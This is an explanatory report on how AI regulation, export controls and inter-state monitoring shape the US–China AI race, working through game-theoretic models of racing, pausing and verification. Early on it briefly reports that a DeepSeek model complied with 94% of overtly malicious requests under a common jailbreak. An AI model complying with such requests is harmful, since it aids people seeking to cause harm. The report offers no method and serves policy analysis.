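# How AI regulation and monitoring shape the international AI race

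## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The international AI race is the competition between states, and the firms based in them, to develop more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The main contestants are the United States and China. They compete over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and over compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run those models. Many participants name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, instead describes a continuing contest for advantage, with no finish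 line.

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy often agree that government rules will determine how the race turns out. Google told the US government in March 2025 that "policy decisions will shape the outcome of the current global AI competition", and used this to argue for light rules at home. Others use the same premise to argue for strict rules.

### Who leads, how fast, and how dangerously

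Someone who says that regulation and monitoring decide the race may mean that they decide who leads, how fast AI advances, or how likely a catastrophe is. Leadership is the easiest to test, because analysts can compare each country's best models and express the gap in months. Speed is about when a capability first exists anywhere, whoever builds it. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, so researchers use very indirect substitutes, such as how well a model's safeguards work. Anthropic, for instance, cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models.

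The three outcomes can change independently. Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries, each choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. A rule that holds both countries to the baseline therefore removes the added danger without changing either country's chance of being first. A rule that holds back only one of them reduces that country's chance of being first and leaves the danger in place, because the model assumes that a single accelerating country exposes both to the full danger. The result for one-sided rules depends heavily on this assumption, and two reckless projects are presumably more dangerous than one.

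"Decide" is also a strong word. It is justified only if a different set of rules would reverse the order of the two countries or move the arrival of some capability by years. A rule that shifts the gap between them by two months only influences the race.

The rival view is that compute, talent, energy and capital decide the race, and that rules matter little. Anthropic comes close to this view on compute. It argues that talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but that none of them helps a developer that has too few chips. It says Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data but lack chips and money, and it cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026. A few weeks of mandatory safety testing looks trivial compared with a gap that large.

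But Anthropic credits the American compute lead partly to export controls, which are rules. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. "Controllable" matters here because it means governments can restrict that access through rules. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the answer. Someone can therefore believe that rules on developers matter little while rules on inputs matter enormously. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether policy or compute decides the race goes away once people say which rules they mean.

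### How a rule could change the race

Regulation affects the race most directly through domestic firms, because tests and paperwork take up engineers and time. For a sense of scale, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, though no law required this and smaller research runs continued. Rules can also help firms. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear duties reduce uncertainty while unclear liability paralyses companies. He concedes that much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, where studies generally find small effects on competitiveness. It is an open question whether those findings apply to AI, where leads are measured in months.

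A rule can also change the rival's catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to match the capability of a leader that has stopped improving. Followers learn from leaders partly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and partly through published techniques and ideas that spread between companies. If American firms must hold new models back for testing, Chinese firms have less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a hypothetical case in which learning from American firms saves China six months. If American firms then delay release by six months, the balance between the two countries may hardly change. The delay would not slow the growth of capability inside the American firms.

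Regulatory divergence means differences between jurisdictions in what AI rules demand, how strict they are and how authorities enforce them. Two countries with the same statute diverge if only one of them employs inspectors. Divergence allows regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm moves or restructures an activity so that a laxer jurisdiction's rules apply to it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the European Union if the rules there proved too onerous, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Such threats are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that firms would leave. Firms may also move for reasons other than regulation. In 2025 Anthropic warned that an energy shortage might push American developers overseas.

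The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad because firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. Lax regulation can spread too. Abiri points to a "Washington effect", in which the United States presses its allies to deregulate. He also cites a forecast by the researchers Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold of a largely fragmented world with occasional harmonisation.

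Finally, rivals learn things from a country's rules. If developers must report their training runs and accidents, a foreign government can better judge their progress, which may reassure or alarm it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an extreme case, a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rival. That state wants to signal that it will not use the advantage against the rival's sovereignty, so that the rival sees no need for a preventive attack. But a government with worse intentions has every reason to send the same signal.

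### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what AI developers or states are doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping a specific commitment. An inspector who reads a data centre's electricity meter is monitoring. She can verify only if there is a promise to check the reading against, such as one that nobody will start a training run above an agreed size. Intelligence services monitor rivals constantly, even when there is no agreement to verify.

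Monitoring firms domestically does not solve the separate problem of monitoring between states, though people often present it as if it did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedded assessors, independent experts with the access of an employee who check a company's safety practices. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, notes that such evaluators "solve the problem inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". Washington could know everything about a training run in California while Beijing knew nothing about it, or did not believe what Washington said about it. Anthropic concedes in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each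 would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### Two games

How much monitoring can achieve depends on what the two sides want, and game theorists describe the possibilities with two simple games. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates reaches AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. The table uses the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1, and each cell gives Country 1's expected payoff followed by Country 2's.

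| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating, whatever Country 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if Country 2 holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 accelerates. The same reasoning applies to Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

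Monitoring helps here only when it leads to a response, since a country that could see its rival holding back would still accelerate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines breakout as an advance that the rival does not answer, and distinguishes it from a contested race. If Country 2 detects cheating with probability q, early enough to accelerate as well, Country 1 expects 7 − 2q from cheating. Once q exceeds one half, this is less than the 6 it gets when both hold back, so holding back together becomes stable. Racing together also remains stable, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back.

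*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an agreement based only on verification becomes unstable if states believe a sudden dash could be decisive. But it adds that with near-real-time checks, such a dash might have to succeed within hours.

Now raise the cost of catastrophe from 1 to 3 and leave the rest alone.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
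|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination game called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each country now wants to do what the other does. If its rival holds back, a country gets 6 by holding back too and 5 by accelerating, so it doesn't need the threat of punishment, but it does need confidence that its rival will hold back. With these numbers, Country 1 should hold back only if it believes the chance that Country 2 will do so is above two thirds, and monitoring can supply that confidence. The switch between the games comes where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected prize from accelerating alone, which is 2 in this example.

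Commentators disagree about which game describes the real race. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that breakout is too easy and too tempting for any arms-control deal to last. Hunter Ash, another commentator, argues that deterrence fails unless the chance of AI-caused doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both and disputes the arithmetic. In its model, the threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), also prefer the stag hunt, arguing that both countries gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe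 practices as a stag hunt.

The answer depends on what leaders believe about c, and the two governments may disagree about it. They are also not equally placed, though the tables treat them as if they were. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges that a country favoured to win may prefer a race to a mutual pause if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely enough. No amount of monitoring would change that preference. Even shared fear of catastrophe may not be enough to prevent a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that at intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can persist once established. They model firms, but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

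### The objection that a rule hands over the lead

The standard argument against regulating alone is that the rival will not follow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this with a model in which each country values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while the other continues falls behind, so both cut safety work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from leaving the danger of catastrophe out of what the countries value. The paper defends the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control over AI is a future one.

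Abiri traces the political version of the argument to President Trump, Vice President Vance, Senator Ted Cruz, OpenAI and Google, among others. Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, but by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down. The argument remains influential in Washington. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson believes America would lose its edge under a moratorium. Qi writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the Chinese experts in the article see both American camps as trying to contain China. If Beijing sees even a slowdown as a move in the race, American restraint will do little to reassure it.

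Abiri rejects three assumptions that the objection depends on: that a lead won through speed lasts, that deregulation speeds up development a good deal, and that the added speed makes the country safer on balance. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If followers catch up that quickly, racing gains the leader little, but a leader that slows down may also lose its place quickly.

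The argument depends on whether China could keep advancing without American work to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without that work. It concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead. *America First* reaches a similar conclusion but admits that it is speculating. Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator, makes a different argument against the objection in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*. He says the United States skipped safeguards to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips it would need to take the lead.

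A more fatalistic objection is that regulation probably won't work, and no pause would last, because each country is so afraid of falling behind the other. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes this objection, then argues against it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An analyst can use a formal model to prove what follows from given payoffs, but the payoffs are guesses, and nobody has measured c. Experiments and simulation games show how people choose under rivalry, though the players risk far less than a government does.

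Laws and export controls in force are real interventions with known dates, so researchers can look for changes afterwards. But governments write these rules with the race already in mind, which makes later changes hard to attribute to the rules. According to Abiri, China's final rules for generative AI of July 2023 kept strict content controls but dropped the draft's blanket licensing. He interprets the change partly as a concession to competition. If Chinese firms later gained ground, the cause might be the lighter rules or the national push that also produced those rules.

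Engineers can establish whether an inspector could detect a hidden training run, but not whether a government would let her into the building. Bitter rivals have sometimes accepted inspection under earlier agreements, though inspectors had different things to count than they would with AI. The most direct evidence is the dealings between the United States and China in 2026, but they are a single case and still under way.

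## Models of racing, pausing and regulating alone

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that *AI and Society* published in 2016, presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. The model has no governments, only several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Later researchers replaced the teams with companies or countries and mostly kept the trade-off between speed and safety. Their conclusions about regulation differ a lot, largely because they make different assumptions about how bad an accident would be and who would suffer from it.

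### Cutting corners to win

Each team in the 2013 model has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

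Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that slightly cuts its safety level s raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance is 80% with five such teams and zero with two teams half as hostile.

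If the two bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The stronger team can keep its safety level no higher than its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. If it were any more careful, the weaker team could gain by taking fewer precautions. Against a bitter enemy (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous.

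In the model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but this is a weaker argument against monitoring than it seems because governments don't have that option. The realistic comparison is between each team knowing only its own capability and every team knowing everyone's, and which is safer depends on the enmity between them. With the two half-hostile teams, the chance of disaster is 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know both. The model also includes no agreements between teams, so it can't be used to study verification.

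### When a rule helps and when it over-regulates

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a rule against skipping safety precautions would help. Their race takes many rounds. In each round, safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers give up nothing and move at a higher speed, s. An unsafe developer also risks, with probability p, a disaster that wipes out its gains. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than perfectly calculating their best strategy.

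When the final prize is close and very large, speed matters most. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers share it s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so both do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize, which makes unsafe behaviour more attractive to copy, so safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

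With an unsafe speed of 1.5, those two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers in the model would all be better off acting safely, but nearly all end up acting unsafely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they act safely without a rule. Below 33%, they are better off acting unsafely, and a rule that slows everybody down makes them worse off.

That lower threshold is questionable because it implies that a 30% chance of disaster is worth accepting to move one and a half times as fast. This may be true for a company risking its own money, but the model measures welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out everyone outside the race. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds when the racers share the damage from a disaster, but outsiders still don't count. The finding that regulation can do harm therefore has little bearing on catastrophes that would hit everyone.

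The model's result on a simple form of regulation carries over better. A developer caught cutting corners loses that round's earnings, but the chance of being caught appears in neither threshold, because one round's earnings are tiny compared with the final prize. Similarly, a fine linked to this year's revenue will not deter a developer who expects to gain far more by winning the race. When the prize is far away, the model's penalty works much better, and the concern in the model becomes that developers may be too cautious.

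*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) develops the point about harmful rules. It starts from an earlier scheme in which developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. If punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it suppresses risk-taking everywhere, including where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. A regulator could avoid this by acting only between the two thresholds, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. Early in a technology's life it knows neither, and later it may be too late to change course.

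An alternative to blanket sanctions is a voluntary pledge. Two developers can agree to be safe, and only those who break the pledge are penalised. Either may refuse, but a developer that was willing to pledge then behaves unsafely too, so the one that refused can't exploit a careful rival. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares three regimes. Without sanctions, unsafe behaviour takes over between the two risk thresholds. Blanket sanctions reduce it there, but also below the lower threshold, where it counts as useful innovation in the model. Sanctions on broken pledges reduce it between the thresholds without reducing low-risk innovation.

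The penalty is the hardest part of the model to apply to countries. In the model, a wronged developer or an outside institution slows down the developer that cheated, and the 2021 paper names the European Union and the United Nations as possible institutions. But no institution can order the American or Chinese AI programme to slow down. Export controls are perhaps the nearest equivalent, and only some countries can use them. A country whose pledge lapses when the other side refuses is also no longer regulating alone.

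### Two countries and one prize

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues was built to model countries. In this model, mutual caution is stable when the shared cost c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected prize from accelerating alone, as the payoff tables above show.

If the rival is already accelerating, the country faces the danger c whatever it does. Holding back lowers its expected prize by the same (0.5 − x)(A − B) without making anyone safer, so regulating alone always leaves it worse off, however large c is.

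This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. If a second accelerating country adds an extra loss k, a country does better by holding back alone when k is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which was 2 in the earlier example. So the case for unilateral restraint (slowing AI development while a rival does not) depends on how much more dangerous two careless projects are than one.

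Their other version spreads the race over time. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. These are C each if both are careful, and F for a country that accelerates while the other is careful. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

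With the earlier values of A = 10, B = 2, x = 1/4 and c = 1, the bracket equals 1, and both countries would race in a single-round game. To prevent a race when AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, careful development must yield at least 1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 10%, about 0.11 more is enough.

This gives ordinary regulation a way to affect the race that people debating pauses tend to miss. A government that buys only well-tested systems, or makes developers pay for accidents, raises the returns to careful work relative to hasty work. If both governments did this, they could prevent a race without agreeing to a pause. This would work best while AGI still looked distant, because the returns earned before AGI matter less as it gets closer.

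### When a country might pause out of self-interest

The two countries in the RAND model are identical and share the same beliefs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one country to be ahead. It examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains) could be in each country's own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it. These are good reasons to look closely at the paper's inputs, though they don't make its reasoning wrong.

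The model has four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control of a superintelligence is measured relative to the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1 because extinction could be far worse than victory is good. Technological uncertainty is about whether anyone can build superintelligence and how much capability it would take. Each country either pauses, which is perfectly safe in the model, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The variables determine which of four "worlds" the countries are in.

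| World | Stable outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Losing control looks so costly that racing offers neither country a real gain |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears being the only one to pause |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake |
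| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe, typically when the two are nearly level |

Subversion matters most for regulating alone. In the RAND model, restraint never benefits a country whose rival is racing, but in this model a country with a large enough lead can be careful and still expect to win safely. The same country would race if the two were nearly level. Anything that preserves a lead could therefore make domestic regulation easier to accept, which is roughly what supporters of export controls in Washington argue.

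A smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a mutual pause. So does more uncertainty, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they argue that it is growing because people increasingly expect serious harm from loss of control. They cite open letters by researchers and public opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, the model depends on what the two governments believe, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence of the US government's beliefs and no evidence of the Chinese government's.

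The 15% risk estimate is even less certain. It comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those surveys cover the total risk from AI, while the model needs the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. In a simplified case, a country is certain to win if it races and certain to lose safely if it pauses. If the winner's advantage is 1 and losing safely is worth 0, racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm from losing control. Pausing is then better if that harm is more than about 5.7 times the value of a safe win. With a 5% risk, the harm would have to be more than 19 times that value. Someone who accepts the rest of the paper could still arrive at a different scenario by changing only the risk estimate, within the range that experts give.

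### How long a leader can stop

None of these models includes calendar time, so none can be used to estimate how many months a leading country could stop for. An estimate can be derived from *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan. Most of the paper is about a game in which two countries agree to pause and monitor each other, but it begins with a leader that stops alone.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a. It also gains from diffusion, the passage of methods and knowledge from the leading country to a follower, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap every month. If the gap is G, the follower's total speed is a + δG. The leader now stops, with the gap at G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed:

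dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting it to zero gives the catch-up time,

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. At its initial speed, the follower would close the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is how people normally quote the lead. But the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because it has less left to learn from the stopped leader.

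For a follower six months behind, u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.132. The logarithm of 1 + u, or 4.9, is about 1.59, and dividing by 0.132 gives a catch-up time of 12 months. Diffusion supplies about four fifths of the follower's speed at first. The follower would catch up in six months if it kept its original speed, but by then it has slowed to less than half that speed and nearly a third of the gap remains. Near the end, it relies on its own research and moves at about a fifth of its original speed.

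The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed both the six-month lead and the twelve-month pause, and Gan worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make them consistent. The calculation therefore does not show that a six-month lead allows a twelve-month pause. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would need diffusion to supply 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would need 58%. Nobody has measured this share directly. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be roughly twice as far behind without American work also suggests that the share is large, but that estimate is a judgement too.

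The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. A six-month lead gives a leader that stops six months before rivals catch up if there is no diffusion, and longer if there is any, at least while research speed stays constant.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Most proposals would have a country slow down rather than stop. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap approaches (v − a)/δ. If v is at least a, the follower never overtakes, because diffusion shrinks towards zero as the gap closes and the leader can match the follower's own research. If v is below a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes the race first.

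In the constant-speed example, a is about a fifth of the speed at which both countries were originally moving, so the leader could slow down by almost four fifths and stay in front. But any slowdown narrows the gap and shortens the catch-up time, leaving the leader less time to react. At v = a, the lead is still positive but too small to be useful in practice.

Gan also runs a simulation in which compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. At full speed, the leader devotes half of its compute to capability research, and it keeps its lead as long as that share stays above about 0.86%. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The minimum share is low because, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. Pace grows with the square root of research compute, so the leader can match the follower with less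 than 2% of the research compute it uses at full speed. If the follower's own research ran at half the leader's pace, the minimum share would be 12.5%. How far a country can slow down alone thus depends on how good its rival is without help, which is very hard for outsiders to observe while the rival is getting help.

A government can also gain time by slowing the follower. In the constant-speed case, a 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the simulation, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3.

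The cuts to research represent restrictions on hardware, and the cut to diffusion represents better protection of algorithms. The cuts differ in size and the model leaves out their cost, so the results don't show that protecting algorithms works better than restricting hardware. None of the cuts has a transformative effect. Even halving diffusion, which would be a remarkable achievement for any security programme, gains less than three months.

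### Domestic rules while a rival races

The most surprising finding in *Agreements Have a Clock* is that some rules that make a country safer on its own make the world more dangerous. The simulation runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. At that speed, the leader's own AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that again comes from the AI Futures Project, and three quarters of the danger accumulates in the last three months. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. The follower gains this knowledge at half the leader's rate and never slows down.

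A risk ceiling lets the leader advance only as fast as it can without exceeding a set level of danger per month. A lag on research models requires the leader to do its research with AI models that are some months old. With the follower left out, the ceiling lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%.

If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe from either is 80%. If the follower races but the leader is under the ceiling, the probability rises to 97%, and under the lag it rises to 87%. The table compares these results with some alternatives. A compute floor fixes the shares of compute that go to research and safety for the whole period and gives the rest to customers. The assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes greatly affects the results, so the last column shows them without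 it.

| Leader's policy | Global catastrophe probability if the first arrival ends the danger | Part of it that comes from the follower | Global probability if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Safety research raised to 25% of compute, research not cut | 57% | 16% | 99% |
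| Compute floor: 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Compute floor: 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag do badly because they slow the leader down near the finish. The ceiling binds there because monthly danger is highest near the end. While the leader spends extra months close to the finish, the follower keeps learning from it and almost catches up. There are then two very capable AI programmes, one of which has done half the safety work, and under the first-arrival assumption each month of delay exposes the world to both for another month.

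The compute floor instead spreads the delay across the whole period. It brings the probability down to 41% only by combining the slowdown with more safety research. If the leader slows down but keeps safety research at its usual 5% of compute, the lowest probability it can reach with a constant research share is 57%. Raising safety research to 25% without slowing down also gives 57%. The 12-month pause depends on safety research too. The probability is 29% if the leader gives the idle compute to safety research, but 71% if it gives that compute to customers.

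A government worried about its lead has reason to prefer the safety-only rule, because it takes compute from customers and not from capability research. The leader keeps the same catch-up time as in a full race, so in this model the objection that regulation hands over the lead doesn't apply to this kind of rule. In practice, revenue from the lost customers would have funded future research, and the model leaves that out.

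### What the instrument results depend on

The results depend mostly on the first-arrival assumption. Gan suggests that the first country to finish might end the danger from the other through some defensive intervention, but doesn't describe what that would be. If it can't, the second country also finishes and adds its own danger. Domestic rules then no longer have a perverse effect. The probability is 99% in a race, 99% under the ceiling and 97% under the lag, so the lag helps slightly. The 12-month pause, by far the best policy in the other column, still leaves the probability at 94%.

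Whether a fast or slow leader does better also depends on whether the first arrival ends the danger. If it does, a compute floor with 5% research does better than one with 0.85% (41% against 67%), because the leader finishes sooner. If it doesn't, the slower leader does better (67% against 86%), because the follower has less to copy and so has more time to build up safety knowledge before it reaches the dangerous stages. Whether a leading country should speed up or slow down therefore depends on whether winning would let it make its rival's AI safe. People who want their own country to win usually assume that it would.

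The follower's safety work matters almost as much. With a compute floor of 7.7% for research and 25% for safety, and both countries continuing to the end, the global probability is 90%. It would fall to 51% if the follower did as much safety research as a full-speed leader, and to 35% if the follower instead kept its usual programme and adopted half of the leader's safety progress. That last result is in tension with the advice to cut diffusion, because a country that keeps its methods secret to protect its lead would still need some way to share its safety research.

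The results also depend on the pace of progress. If the 18 months become 36, the probability is 87% under a race and 49%, instead of 29%, under the best unilateral pause. Anyone can check the catch-up formula on paper, but the instrument figures come from simulations that Gan wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude and reports having checked. Gan warns that the paper's numerical checks "do not prove universal policy rankings".

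The follower in these simulations also races at full speed, with its compute growing on the same schedule, whether the leader sprints, slows or stops. The model by Armstrong and colleagues and the one from RAND are about how the rival reacts. Unilateral restraint would look much better than it does here if the rival relaxed when the leader slowed down, and worse if the rival saw an opening and invested heavily.

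## Models of monitoring and mutual restraint

If the country leading the AI race pauses alone, it must restart before its rival catches up. If both countries pause, the gap between them does not change, so the pause can last much longer. In the simulations behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of a global catastrophe is 27% with a 12-month mutual pause, compared with 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months. Extending the mutual pause lowers the chance to 7% at 24 months and 2.3% at 36 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a 24-month mutual pause.

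Each country would gain by secretly advancing its AI while the other waits, so Gan built a game in which two countries buy monitoring. They need enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, but if it costs too much, they would rather race.

### The payoffs

Each country in the game values its own survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and it expects half of that control if both countries pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

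| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never responds (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing yields a payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.5 for pausing, if the rival pauses, and 1.0, compared with 0.6, if the rival advances.

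The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings per month that a secret advance would produce. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays 27m up front and then either keeps the pause or secretly advances. A finding is useful only if it arrives within the response window, w, the time a country has to detect a secret advance and act before it loses its position. If a finding arrives in time, the country that kept the pause can restart, and both then get the racing payoff of 1.0. It has a reason to do so, because waiting would leave it with 0.6.

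### Deterrence and consent

Suppose the rival is complying. The chance that monitoring misses a secret advance for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets 3.2 if monitoring misses it and 1.0 if not, so it does no better than by complying when

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m must be at least 0.0319 to deter cheating. At that minimum rate, detection takes 31 months on average, and the chance of detection within the window is only about 32%. This is enough because a country that cheats successfully gains 0.7, while one that gets caught loses 1.5.

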